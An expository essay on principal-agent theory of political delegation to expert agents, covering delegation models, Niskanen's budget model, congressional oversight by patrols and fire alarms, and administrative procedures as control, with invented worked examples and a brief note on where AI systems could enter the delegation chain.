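# Principal-agent theory of political delegation when the agent knows far more than its principals

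## Principals, agents and what a gap in expertise means

Principal-agent theory is a branch of economics and political science that studies what happens when one party acts on another's behalf. The principal is the person or body that delegates some of its authority, and the agent is the one who acts with it. The economist Stephen Ross (1973) gave an early formal definition that covers "the state and the governed" as well as employer and employee. Economists developed much of the theory to analyse insurance and contracts. Political scientists later applied it to elections, legislatures and bureaucracies, where the agent often knows much more about the job than the principal does.

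In an invented example, a legislature wants less of an industrial solvent in drinking water. Few of its members know what concentration is dangerous, so they pass a statute telling an environmental agency to set a safe limit, with some regard to cost. The legislature is the principal and the agency is the agent. The agency's toxicologists review the evidence and conclude that harm starts at around 12 micrograms per litre. Legislators with the same evidence, and the training to understand it, would have chosen a limit of 10. But the agency's staff care more about health and less about water bills than most legislators do, so they set the limit at 6. The difference of 4 micrograms per litre is drift, the gap between what the agent does and what the principal would have wanted with the same knowledge.

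The legislature cannot calculate that 4. It sees a limit of 6, which a perfectly loyal agency would also have chosen if the solvent were more harmful.

The toxicology is hidden information, meaning facts about the world that the agent learns before it acts. There may be hidden action too, since the legislature can't easily tell whether the toxicologists spent two years on the evidence or copied a neighbouring country's number. The older terms, from insurance, are adverse selection for hidden information and moral hazard for hidden action. Gailmard (2013), in *Principal Agent Models of Legal Institutions*, a set of lecture slides, suggests "uncontrollable actions" as a better label for hidden action. His example shows why, and it also shows that some agency problems have little to do with expertise. A politician splits a fixed budget between public services and private perks. The public sees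 the split but can respond only by refusing re-election. If it demands too much, the politician does better by taking a large sum now and losing office. So the public asks for less than the whole budget, and the politician delivers exactly that and is always re-elected. The public loses money although nobody has concealed anything from it, and more transparency would not get the money back.

### The chain from voters to officials

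The legislature in the example is also an agent, because voters chose it. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, treats parliamentary government as a chain of four such relationships, in which each agent becomes the principal of the next. A later volume with the same title compares these links across 17 West European countries from 1945 onwards. An AI system could be introduced at any of them.

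| Principal | Agent | In the solvent case | Where an AI system could enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voters | Members of parliament | Voters elect candidates who promise cleaner water | It advises voters on candidates |
| Parliament | Prime minister and cabinet | Parliament passes the statute and expects the cabinet to carry it out | It drafts the bill, or checks the cabinet's reports for parliament |
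| Cabinet | Individual minister | The cabinet gives the environment minister the file | It briefs the minister |
| Minister | Civil servants | The minister has officials set the limit | It estimates the toxicity, or sets the limit itself |

A system that checks the cabinet's reports strengthens a principal if it checks them well. A system that estimates toxicity for officials becomes a fifth link in the chain if they sign off on whatever number it produces, even if no statute mentions it. Citizens could also delegate a decision directly to a system, bypassing legislators and ministers. The definitions don't rule this out. Gailmard defines an agent as an actor whose action affects the principal's welfare, which implies no duty of loyalty.

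Strøm thinks the parliamentary chain of delegation is well suited to dealing with adverse selection but less certain to deal with moral hazard. Roughly, parliamentary systems are good at vetting people before they get power, largely through parties, and weaker at watching them afterwards. He also warned that the screening devices were decaying. This decay matters for expert agents because a principal who can't follow the agent's work depends more on having picked the right agent.

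### The spatial model

Much of the formal work on delegation to experts uses one simple picture. Put every possible outcome on a line. The principal's favourite point is 0 and the agent's is b, so b is the agent's bias. The agent picks a policy p. Chance adds a shock ω (omega), which the agent sees beforehand and the principal doesn't. Then:

outcome x = p + ω; principal's loss = x²; agent's loss = (x − b)²

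In the solvent case, p is how lenient the limit is, ω is how much more poisonous the solvent is than people had supposed, and x is the resulting harm to water drinkers, measured from the level the legislature thinks acceptable. (Real harm is closer to concentration times potency, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.) Because the distance is squared, a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1, so both sides dislike gambles.

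Suppose the shock averages zero and has variance σ². If the legislature writes the limit into the statute itself, its best choice is p = 0, the outcome is ω, and the expected loss is σ². If it delegates, the agency observes ω and sets p = b − ω. The shock cancels, the outcome is always b, and the legislature loses b². The legislature therefore does better by delegating whenever b² is smaller than σ². The informational gain is the removal of σ² through the agency's use of its knowledge, and b² is the loss from drift. Real legislatures also have options in between, such as letting the agency choose only within set bounds.

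Gailmard's slides give a version with small whole numbers. The state of the world is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The principal wants a policy equal to the state, and the agent wants one unit more. The principal loses one "jolly" for each unit of error, so the loss is linear rather than squared. The following calculations are illustrative and not from the slides. A principal that decides alone should pick 3 and will miss by 1.2 on average. The agent always misses by 1, so delegating is slightly better. With only three possible states, the principal deciding alone misses by about 0.67 on average and should keep the decision. With 99 states, it misses by almost 25 on average and would do better delegating even to an agent with a bias of 24.

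Taken at face value, then, the case for delegation gets stronger as the agent's advantage grows, and citizens who know almost nothing should accept almost any expert. This follows from the set-up, but both options are bad, since a principal who delegates to an agent with bias 24 still ends up 24 units from where it wants to be. The argument also conveniently assumes that the principal knows b and how widely ω can vary, though not ω itself, and that b stays the same however much cleverer the agent becomes. The theory's many other results about oversight, discretion and the choice of agents rest on convenient assumptions of their own, so we need to ask which of them still hold when the gap in expertise is extreme and which hold only while it is modest.

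Even small biases can add up to a large loss when delegation has several links. Suppose that each of the four agents in the table stands one unit further from the voters than its own principal does, all in the same direction, and that σ² is 9. (These numbers are invented too.) A principal that looks only at the next link compares a loss of 1 from delegating with a loss of 9 from deciding without expert knowledge, so it delegates. The official at the end of the chain then chooses a policy 4 units from what the voters want, and they lose 16, which is more than they would have lost under a limit set without expert knowledge.

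### Three kinds of gap

"The agent knows more" can mean several things, and the spatial model represents only one of them.

A minister may not know how many of the country's bridges have cracked girders, while her inspectors do. This is an information gap, meaning that the agent has facts the principal lacks but could use. An honest report would close the gap, and the minister could then rank the repairs and find the money. Getting an honest report may be hard, since inspectors who want a bigger budget have a reason to exaggerate the damage.

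An evaluation gap exists when the principal cannot tell good work from bad even after seeing all of it. Suppose a minister has the toxicologists' complete file on the solvent, and so every fact the agency has. The studies used rats and large doses, so someone had to choose a curve to extrapolate down to the traces in tap water. One curve implies a threshold below which the solvent is harmless, while another implies some risk at any dose. The minister still can't tell whether the choice of curve was sound toxicology or a respectable way to reach the number the agency wanted. Waiting for results won't help much, because any cancers will appear decades later and be hard to distinguish from those with other causes.

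A principal that can't judge the agent's work may do harm by trying to hold the agent to account. Stephenson and Gersen (2023), in *Over-Accountability*, describe situations in which fully rational but imperfectly informed citizens reward bad actions instead of good ones, so that effective accountability makes the agent's conduct worse. In the solvent case, newspapers might run a scare story about levels that toxicologists know are harmless, and the head of the agency might slash the limit anyway because doing nothing would look negligent and cost her the job. Stephenson and Gersen call this essentially an information problem, which suggests that better-informed citizens would stop rewarding the wrong actions. Informing citizens is a much less promising remedy, however, if they could not use the information.

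An option gap exists when the agent can devise policies that the principal could not have described, permitted or forbidden in advance. Suppose parliament caps government borrowing, and the finance ministry then has private firms build hospitals and signs thirty-year contracts to pay for their use. The payments look a lot like debt service, but under some accounting rules they don't count towards the cap. Legislators would surely have had a view on such contracts if anyone had described them when they wrote the law, but nobody did, so the law doesn't deliberately permit or forbid them. An option gap can't arise in the spatial model, because every policy is a point on a line that both sides can see.

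Contract theorists have studied something close to this gap in expertise. In *When are Robust Contracts Linear?* (Walton and Carroll, 2019), the principal doesn't know what actions might follow from a contract, can't assign them probabilities, and wants the contract with the best worst-case outcome. Walton and Carroll prove that if the possible responses satisfy two conditions, richness and responsiveness, a linear contract (roughly, one that gives the agent a fixed share of what it produces) is optimal.

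Paying the agent a share of the output can guarantee the principal a minimum average income, even if the principal doesn't know what the agent will do. Suppose the agent receives half of the output, and the principal knows of only one action the agent could take, which yields 100 and costs the agent 25 in effort. The agent can therefore secure 50 − 25 = 25 for itself. It will prefer an action the principal doesn't know about only if that action leaves it with at least 25 on average after effort. The agent's half of the output must then be worth at least 25 on average, and so must the principal's half.

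The floor exists only because the principal can measure the output and divide it, which it can't do with safe drinking water. The argument also fails if the principal has to rely on the agent's own account of how much it produced. So an option gap does much less harm when there is no evaluation gap, and having both is much worse than having either one alone.

Most of the classic political models include only the information gap. In Gailmard's example, which is typical, the principal knows that there are five possible states and exactly what the agent wants, but not which state has occurred. If someone reliable told it the state, it would choose the right policy at once.

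### What the standard model takes for granted

There is no single set of axioms to test against an extreme gap. *Accountability and Principal-Agent Models (2012)*, a handbook chapter, presents the theory as a highly flexible family of models, and Gailmard's slides raise the awkward question of whether any pattern exists that some member of the family cannot explain. An appeal to "principal-agent theory" in general therefore settles very little. The political scientist Gary Miller drew up a useful checklist in a 2005 review of the field. In his account the core model has six assumptions:

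1. The agent's action, together with chance, determines a payoff to the principal.
2. The principal can observe the outcome but not the action.
3. The principal and the agent want different things.
4. The principal has coherent preferences and moves first, by offering a contract.
5. Both sides know the structure of the game, including the effects of the available actions, and both know that the agent is rational. The principal can therefore work out how the agent will respond to any offer.
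6. The principal can impose whichever contract suits it best, and the agent takes it or leaves it.

The evaluation gap conflicts with the assumption that the principal can observe outcomes. A legislature that reads a limit of 6 in the official gazette knows what the limit is, but not whether the public is safer. The option gap conflicts with the assumption that the game is common knowledge. Other assumptions on the list can fail in ordinary politics. A committee with a good staff may know as much as the agency, an agency full of the majority's supporters may want the same limit as the majority, and a legislature of several hundred people may have no coherent preferences. None of the assumptions requires the agent to be a person, though an AI system fits some of them better than others.

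Gailmard notes that scholars also disagree about whether a game must have the principal bind itself irrevocably at the start to count as a "principal-agent model". That assumption is often reasonable for a firm with enforceable contracts, but less so for a legislature, which can promise to respect an agency's findings and later repeal the statute.

Experiments have tested the take-it-or-leave-it assumption. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or vetoes the proposal. A veto leaves both with nothing. If both players are purely selfish, the proposer should offer next to nothing. Whitford, Bottom and Miller's *The (Negligible) Benefit of Moving First* reports experiments on principal-agent contracts, which have a similar structure. The principals made large concessions towards an equal division, and agents were at times willing to punish a principal,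 as responders are in ultimatum games. These were bargains over money, so they are only indirect evidence about legislatures and agencies. But they suggest that the formal right to move first confers less power than the model implies, and an agent whose expertise the principal can't replace presumably has more to bargain with than the agents in the experiments did.

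## The early fear that experts rule their political masters, 1918–1979

The German sociologist Max Weber worried about officials who know more than their masters half a century before economists modelled the problem. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe his ideal type of bureaucracy (a deliberately simplified model) as a hierarchy of disciplined, professional officials who follow impersonal rules and hold their posts on merit. Weber admired the technical efficiency of such a bureaucracy but thought it very hard to command.

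In *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published after his death, the political master faces trained officials as "the 'dilettante' who stands opposite the 'expert'", in the usual English translation. Weber thought this held whether the master was a parliament, a people with the right to call referendums, or a king. An absolute monarch was if anything the most helpless. Frederick the Great issued decrees against serfdom, and by Weber's account the Prussian administration simply ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. (The story is weaker evidence than Weber made it. Officials who dislike an order, or who fear the local landowners, can ignore it however well the king understands the subject.)

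Officials also protect their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber called the official secret an invention of bureaucracy and thought officials defended it far beyond fields such as diplomacy, where secrecy has some use. A badly informed parliament suits officials because it has little power over them.

In a 1918 pamphlet on parliament and government in Germany, Weber traced officials' power to two kinds of knowledge, their technical training and the facts that reach them only because they run the administration. He wanted parliament to have a right of inquiry, so that its committees could see the files and question officials under oath. This is a sensible way to obtain information that officials hold, such as the results of toxicologists' rat studies, but it is much less use for deciding which curve to fit to those results, unless parliament can find a toxicologist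 of its own.

Weber made one exception, for businesses, which often know their own trade better than officials do because a firm that gets its figures wrong loses money and an official who does so usually doesn't. This is awkward for a democracy, since the people best able to contradict the regulator are then the ones it regulates.

### Lowi and the vague statute

Theodore Lowi's *The End of Liberalism* (1969, revised 1979, anniversary edition 2009) argued that American government already worked rather like this. In Lowi's account, the state had grown as Congress took on whatever the major organised groups demanded and delegated each job to an agency, which became the captive of the groups it dealt with. *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (1990), a short essay on the book, quotes him calling the result "the atrophy of institutions of popular control".

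The political theorist Peter Levine, in *on government versus governance, or the rule of law versus pragmatism*, gives examples of such statutes. Congress told the Federal Power Commission to set "just and reasonable rates". It expected the Agriculture Department to keep farmers' incomes up, keep food prices reasonable for consumers, and serve the public interest. Congress could take credit for these promises and investigate the department when it did something unpopular.

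Legislators left open a choice they knew enough to make, since deciding whether they would rather help farmers or shoppers requires no agronomy. The choice passed to whoever could pay people to read the official journal of proposed rules, file comments and appeal against decisions. The agency's experts could not settle it either. As Levine notes in summarising Lowi, science cannot answer a question like "what is safe?", because the answer depends on how much risk people will accept and at what price.

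Lowi wanted what he called juridical democracy, in which the federal government would act only where Congress could write a clear rule, enact it democratically and enforce it fully. He asked the Supreme Court to strike down any delegation that lacked clear standards, as it had in the Schechter case of 1935, when it threw out a statute that let the president approve codes of conduct for whole industries. He also wanted presidents to veto vague bills, agencies to issue clear general rules, and Congress to codify those rules periodically and pass laws that expire. *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* finds no sign that he objected to the substance of the welfare state.

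How well this would work for the solvent depends on what counts as a clear standard. If Congress must write the limit in micrograms into the statute, it loses the benefit of the agency's knowledge. But Congress could write "no more than one extra cancer per million people, regardless of the effect on water bills". Legislators can choose that target without knowing toxicology, and the agency can use its expertise to set the limit that meets it.

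The second version seems clearly better, and it puts the value judgement back where Lowi wanted it. But legislators still can't tell whether a limit of 6 meets the target. Clear standards cure vagueness, and an evaluation gap can survive them. If the gap were extreme, Congress would probably have to ask the agency to draft the standard as well. (Lowi's charge was close to one of abdication, for which scholars worked out a test only in the 1990s.)

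Levine contrasts Lowi's view with that of Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel, who argue that modern problems are too varied and change too fast for general statutes. They would let local bodies experiment as long as those bodies share their results. This is persuasive for services such as schools, where results arrive in a few years, but less so for harms that emerge slowly, like the solvent's.

### Niskanen's budget model

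In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the economist William Niskanen expressed the fear of officials as a mathematical model. According to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), a post on the politics blog The Monkey Cage, welfare economists of the time tended to assume that officials selflessly corrected market failures. Niskanen assumed instead that a bureau's head wants the largest possible budget, because salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it. In his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, he developed the argument into a full theory and concluded that most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsors.

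The model turns on how a bureau is paid. A shop sells items one at a time and the customer decides when to stop. A bureau exchanges a whole programme for a whole budget, so it can make an all-or-nothing offer. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, write out the 1971 version as follows, where Q is the quantity of the service:

value to the legislature = aQ − bQ²; cost to the bureau = cQ + dQ²

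The bureau knows the programme's value to the legislature and its cost, but the legislature doesn't know the cost. The bureau asks for the largest budget that covers its costs and doesn't exceed that value.

As an invented example, let Q be the kilometres of old water main replaced in a year. Their value is 100Q − Q² and their cost is 60Q. Each further kilometre is worth about 100 − 2Q and costs 60, so the efficient amount is 20 kilometres. These are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, leaving a surplus of 400.

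The bureau offers the legislature 40 kilometres for 2,400, or nothing. Forty kilometres are worth exactly 2,400 to the legislature, so if the bureau lowers the price by a penny, a legislature that compares the offer with getting nothing will accept. The bureau can't offer more kilometres, because 41 would cost 2,460 and be worth only 2,419. The surplus is now zero, because the first 20 kilometres still produce a gain of 400 but the next 20 lose it. The last kilometre costs 60 and is worth about 20.

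The bureau has laid every metre of pipe at the lowest possible cost, so, as Niskanen himself points out, an auditor studying its cost-effectiveness would find no waste. The programme is nevertheless twice the size it should be. In his worked example, a competitive industry would produce 100 units, a private monopoly 50 and a bureau about 167.

The budget contains fat when the service is cheap to provide. If a kilometre costs 30, the bureau asks for a budget of 2,500 for 50 kilometres, which is the most the legislature would pay for any programme. The work costs 1,500, and the other 1,000 goes on surplus staff or nicer offices. Niskanen warns that an analyst could in principle discover this but should expect no help from the bureau, because it has no incentive to reveal its minimum costs or even to know them.

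If the agent became so much better at its job that the cost fell almost to nothing, the programme could yield a surplus of nearly 2,500. The bureau would still ask for 2,500, and the legislature would still gain nothing. The principal gets none of the benefit of the agent's skill, however great it becomes, whereas in the spatial model a better-informed agent made delegation more attractive relative to deciding alone.

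### What the result depends on

Hidden costs alone don't produce this outcome, and they aren't always necessary. If the legislature knows that a kilometre costs 60 but can vote only yes or no, it still accepts 40 kilometres for 2,400, because refusing would leave it with nothing. If it knows the cost and can also amend the bill, it votes 1,200 for 20 kilometres, and the bureau's scheme fails. So when the legislature is free to amend, the bureau needs both control of the agenda and hidden costs that stop anyone from writing a sensible counter-offer.

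It also needs the legislature to have a bad fallback. Suppose that if the legislature rejects the offer, last year's programme of 10 kilometres for 600 stays in place and gives it a surplus of 300. Any new offer has to match that surplus, so the bureau can now get no more than 30 kilometres. Even a legislature that would get nothing by rejecting an offer might turn it down if accepting would make it only slightly better off, much as agents in the contract experiments of Whitford, Bottom and Miller sometimes punished a principal.

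Conybeare states in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination against its sponsor, which means charging the sponsor the full amount that each kilometre is worth to it.

Miller and Moe object that no sensible legislature would allow this. In the simple version of the model, legislators reveal the most they would pay for every possible programme and then let the bureau choose. Real committees make the final decision, and they can ask for a schedule of costs before saying what they want. They can also insist on a flat price per unit and decide how many units to buy.

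When the true cost is 60, this restores the efficient result. If the bureau quoted 70, the committee would buy only 15 kilometres and the budget would be 1,050, less than the 1,200 from an honest quote. An agency that wants a big budget therefore has a reason not to overprice. The table applies Miller and Moe's formulas to the invented example at both levels of cost.

| Procedure | True cost 60 per km | True cost 30 per km |
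| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient programme at cost | 20 km for 1,200; legislature gains 400 | 35 km for 1,050; legislature gains 1,225 |
| All-or-nothing offer | 40 km for 2,400; gains 0 | 50 km for 2,500; gains 0 |
| Flat price, bureau knows what the committee would pay | 20 km for 1,200; gains 400 | 25 km for 1,250; gains 625 |
| Flat price, bureau must quote without knowing | 20 km for 1,200; gains 400 | 35 km for 1,050; gains 1,225 |

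The bureau does gain from lying when the service is cheap and it knows the committee's demand. It quotes 50 instead of 30, and the committee buys 25 kilometres. The programme is then too small, the reverse of the usual complaint about bureaucrats. But the legislature keeps 625, and would still do so even if the true cost fell to zero. A crude rule for buying by the unit gives the principal some protection against an agent whose costs it can't estimate.

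Miller and Moe also arrive at 40, but in their account the legislature is mostly responsible. If members who are unusually keen on water mains control the committee, they will push the largest programme they can through the full chamber, and the bureau gets 40 whether or not it knew the committee's demand. (Agenda control over a divided principal later became a large subject.) But the keen members still need votes from the rest of the chamber. If the members in the middle value the programme at 75Q − Q² while the legislature as a whole values it at 100Q − Q², nothing above 15 will pass, and the country replaces too few pipes.

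The evidence on which procedure prevails is mixed. Miller and Moe cite a congressional debate over support aircraft, in which the Harrier had a procurement price of $4.6 million and the committee seemed free to order as many or as few as it liked. They also cite studies that found appropriations committees frugal. They think Niskanen's model best fits a local school board that puts a tax proposal to the voters, because a large electorate is fairly passive and can only say yes or no. This is worrying if the principal is the citizenry, because voters can't easily ask for a cost schedule and have no committee of their own to bargain for them.

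### When the agent can read the principal

The more reassuring rows of the table assume that the bureau doesn't know what the committee would pay, or can't exploit that knowledge. Miller and Moe concede that the bureau learns over time, since every budget the committee approves reveals something about its demand, while the cost figures the committee receives may reveal nothing. They think it helps the committee that its membership and priorities change, that the bureau's aim is obvious, and that the committee writes the rules of the process.

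An agent that predicts much better than its principal would quickly learn the committee's demand, which moves the outcome up a row. If the agent can also submit any cost schedule it likes, it can claim that each programme costs almost exactly what the committee would pay for it. Miller and Moe show that a representative committee then loses its whole surplus and output returns to Niskanen's level. So the flat-price rule protects the principal, without requiring it to know much. They oppose some reforms meant to make budgeting more rational, because a committee that spells out its goals in detail shows the bureau how much it can extract.

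But a price per unit, like the output shares in Walton and Carroll's contracts, fails when there is an evaluation gap. Anyone can count fighter aircraft, and an engineer can check a kilometre of pipe. If the committee can't recognise a unit, though, an agent paid by the unit has an incentive to supply something that only looks like one.

Most of this pessimism rests on the assumption that, in ordinary politics, nobody on the principal's side could match what the officials knew. None of the three writers thought this was inevitable. Weber saw committees of inquiry and well-informed businesses as exceptions, and the interest groups Lowi described plainly had experts. Niskanen wanted rival bureaus to compete for the same work, under something like antitrust rules to stop them colluding, and Miller and Moe agree that competition would reveal information about true costs.

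But Weber and Niskanen offered these mainly as reforms, and Lowi saw the groups' knowledge as part of the problem. They paid less attention to how much legislators might already be learning from rival agencies, water companies and angry constituents. If these outsiders can judge the agency's work, the legislature doesn't need to become expert. But if they know as little as the legislature does, they can complain about visible results but can't tell whether a better programme was possible or what it should have cost.

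## Police patrols, fire alarms and procedural control, 1983–1989

Around 1980, those who argued that American agencies were outside political control usually pointed to how little Congress seemed to watch them. Committees held few hearings, approved appointments and budgets with little scrutiny, and often had members who knew little about what the agencies did. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, Weingast and Moran (1983) tested the claim that agencies were independent against the opposite view, that Congress controls what they decide, by studying the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive selling.

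Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a 1982 magazine article, explains why counting hearings can't show whether Congress controls an agency. An agency that knows a committee can cut its budget or humiliate its chairman at a hearing will try not to provoke the committee, which then has no reason to hold a hearing. But an agency that Congress has forgotten about doesn't face hearings either. The two theories, control and neglect, are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same observations.

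The solvent example from earlier makes the problem look worse. Suppose the legislature would want a limit of 10, the agency sets 10, and no hearing follows. The staff may have wanted 6 and been afraid of the committee, or they may have wanted 10 all along. There would also be no hearing if the agency set 6 and nobody in the legislature could tell that this was too strict. So we'd expect no hearing whether the agency is obedient, agrees with the legislature, or has drifted in a way nobody can detect.

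### The test on the Federal Trade Commission

Weingast and Moran tested whether the agency's work changed when the committee's preferences did, as it should have if the committee was in control. They measured senators' preferences by the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. They measured the agency's choices by the share of its cases that it brought under each law it enforces.

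Their estimates cover 1964 to 1976. When the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer protection law. It brought smaller shares under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses, and under old laws on labelling fur, wool and textiles.

They also reinterpreted the FTC's famous quarrel with Congress. In the 1970s the FTC took on oil companies, cereal makers, undertakers and television advertising aimed at children. In 1979 the Senate held angry hearings, and Congress went on to halt several of the FTC's projects and curb its powers. They saw a new committee punishing the agency for doing what the old committee had wanted, whereas the press saw Congress finally catching a runaway agency. Most of the rules that drew criticism had started in Congress or come from its prodding, and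 the FTC's chairman had previously been chief of staff of the Senate committee that oversaw it. After the 1976 election, only two of the six members of the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC had served on it the year before. The subcommittee's average liberal rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

The explanation is plausible, but the statistical estimates stop before the reversal, so they don't test it. The correlation up to 1976 could also have another cause, since a popular consumer movement might have influenced senators and commissioners at the same time.

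The political scientist Terry Moe attacked the FTC studies in 1987. By the account in Wikisum's *Moe*, a graduate students' summary of his article, he objected that theories of "congressional dominance" assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which establishes only that it is possible. He also thought they neglected the other institutions that influence agencies. (The president nominates the FTC's commissioners, for example.)

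A further limitation, which matters more for expert agents, is that the study doesn't address whether the FTC sued the right lenders. That is much harder for a committee to judge than the number of cases the FTC brings under each statute.

Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) covers many more agencies, using 14,431 agency "infractions" collected from inspectors' reports, official lists of management problems and newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each within a year and whether the problem reappeared the next year. Infractions that drew a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones that didn't. I expect some of that difference comes from selection, because committees tend to hold hearings when the threat of new legislation is credible. More importantly, the data include only infractions that somebody had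 already noticed.

Congress may also have been less silent than it looked. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Researchers still disagree about how much it controls them.

### Two kinds of oversight

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that critics of Congress had been looking for the wrong kind of oversight. They distinguished police-patrol oversight from fire-alarm oversight. In a police patrol, the principal routinely inspects samples of the agent's work, as when committee staff read every twentieth decision about water safety. With a fire alarm, rules let affected third parties complain, and the principal looks only when someone objects. For example, a water company can see the agency's evidence, challenge it and telephone its senator.

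Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Patrols take a lot of time, mostly on decisions nobody minds, and a small sample will miss most of the bad ones. Voters rarely thank legislators for patrolling. An alarm brings the legislator a specific grievance and a constituent who will be grateful for help. McCubbins and Schwartz also thought alarms worked better when statutes were vague, since an inspector may not know what counts as a violation until someone complains. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, add that direct monitoring defeats one of the main purposes of delegation, which is to free the legislature for other work.

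Fire alarms save the legislature work because other people do the monitoring. Those people have to notice an agency's decision, work out how it will affect them and present a case. In *The Political Economy of Law*, McNollgast (the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast) draws on the economist Mancur Olson to explain who is likely to do this. For a given total stake, a group is more likely to get a hearing if it is small, already exists for some other purpose and has members who want the same thing.

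Suppose that too strict a limit on the solvent would cost three manufacturers $2 million each, and too lax a limit would cost three million water drinkers $2 each. The total is $6 million either way. If a lawyer and a toxicologist together cost $500,000, any one of the manufacturers would be willing to pay the full $500,000, but no water drinker would. A legislature that relies on alarms will therefore hear much more about strict limits than about lax ones.

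Someone also has to respond to a fire alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars had explained the institutions of political control much better than why individual legislators decide to intervene in an agency's decisions.

### Procedures as a means of control

Complaints come too late if the agency has already acted and people have adjusted to the result. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) therefore treated the rules for how agencies make decisions as a second means of control, alongside monitoring, rewards and punishments.

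The main American example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under the Act, as Asimow describes it in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, an agency must give public notice of a proposed rule, let any interested person comment in writing, and state the basis and purpose of the rule it adopts. The rule cannot take effect until thirty days after publication. Lawyers usually defend such requirements as fair to the people affected. The requirements also help legislators, because the agency has to announce its plans while there is still time to stop it, and the comments show who opposes the rule.

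The legislature can also decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence does not settle whether traces of the solvent are harmful. The limit will be strict if manufacturers must prove that the solvent is safe, but there may be no limit if the agency must prove that it is dangerous. Legislators who know no toxicology can therefore decide what happens in every doubtful case. In American law, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk.

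Rules on standing, which determine who may take the agency to court, work similarly. If manufacturers can sue and water drinkers can't, the agency risks being sued only for making its limit too strict.

McNollgast calls such arrangements "deck-stacking". A legislature can stack the deck without knowing whether the right limit is 10 or 12, as long as it knows which groups it wants to please and roughly what they want. Politicians are usually very good at judging this. According to *Political Origins of APA* (2015), the 1946 act also began a body of law that biases policy towards the status quo.

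It is less clear that stacking the deck works in practice. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines the notice-and-comment process when Medicare, the American health programme for older people, changed how it paid doctors. The agency responded more to the doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to benefit. This suggests that opening a process to everyone can favour whoever has most to lose, though it doesn't show that Congress had little influence over the agency.

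These procedures are also much less effective when there is an evaluation gap. Often a judge decides whether a party has met its burden of proof, and she knows no more toxicology than the legislators do. She can check that the agency answered each serious comment, but an agent far more expert than its critics could answer every comment convincingly, whether or not it was right. The remaining protection would come from simple rules that don't require anyone to assess the argument, such as the thirty-day wait.

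### When the coalition changes

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, begin with the 1977 revision of the Clean Air Act. Such a law is a bargain among legislators and the president, each of whom will later be tempted to press the agency for better terms than the bargain gave them. McCubbins and colleagues see the agency's structure and procedures as an agreement made in advance to limit this pressure. Agreeing in advance matters because the parties may be unable to agree on overturning a policy once the agency has adopted it.

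A later coalition can rewrite the agreement or appoint people who will read it differently. If Weingast and Moran are right, the FTC got into trouble because it had served one committee so well that it was vulnerable to the next. Legislators who want their policy to last may therefore prefer an agency that nobody, including themselves, can easily redirect.

These procedures also delay the use of the agency's expertise. Suppose new research shows that the solvent is twice as poisonous as everyone thought. An agency with a free hand can halve the limit within months, but it can do the same when its new principals simply dislike the solvent industry. A statute that requires years of hearings before any change slows the agency in both cases. The legislature protects its bargain from its successors by giving up some of the informational gain, and it gives up more when the agent learns quickly.

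Opponents of the policy also have a say in the design, and they may accept an agency only if its procedures are slow enough to keep it from doing much. So we can't infer from elaborate procedures that somebody designed them to make the agency effective or obedient.

### Avoiding complaints instead of errors

An agent that wants to stay out of trouble will try to avoid whatever triggers an alarm, which may differ from avoiding mistakes. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare the problem with grading. Students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant gives them a surprisingly low mark, but never when the mark is surprisingly high. Applicants for public benefits behave the same way.

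Suppose an office has 100 borderline claims, of which 30 are valid, and it can't tell which ones. If it grants them all, it makes 70 mistakes and receives no complaints. If it refuses them all, it makes only 30 mistakes but may have 100 angry applicants. A legislature that judged the office by its complaints would reward it for making more than twice as many errors. (Whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment is a separate question, and the legislature might reasonably think that it is.)

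Prendergast (2001), in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, argues that this problem is particularly hard to avoid with public employees and gives evidence from the Los Angeles police. Officers there appear to have responded to increased oversight by fighting crime less, to avoid being investigated.

Formal oversight of the Los Angeles Police Department rose sharply in 1998, around the time of the Rampart corruption scandal, and fell again in late 2002. Arrests per crime fell by about 40 per cent after oversight rose, and returned to their original level after it fell. Officers called their new approach under the increased oversight "drive and wave". Arrests for drug offences and prostitution fell by almost half and then also recovered.

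The pattern did not appear in the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, even at stations surrounded by areas that the city police patrolled. Other agencies working in the city police's territory did not change how many arrests they made either. A general change in crime or in public attitudes to the police is therefore an unlikely explanation.

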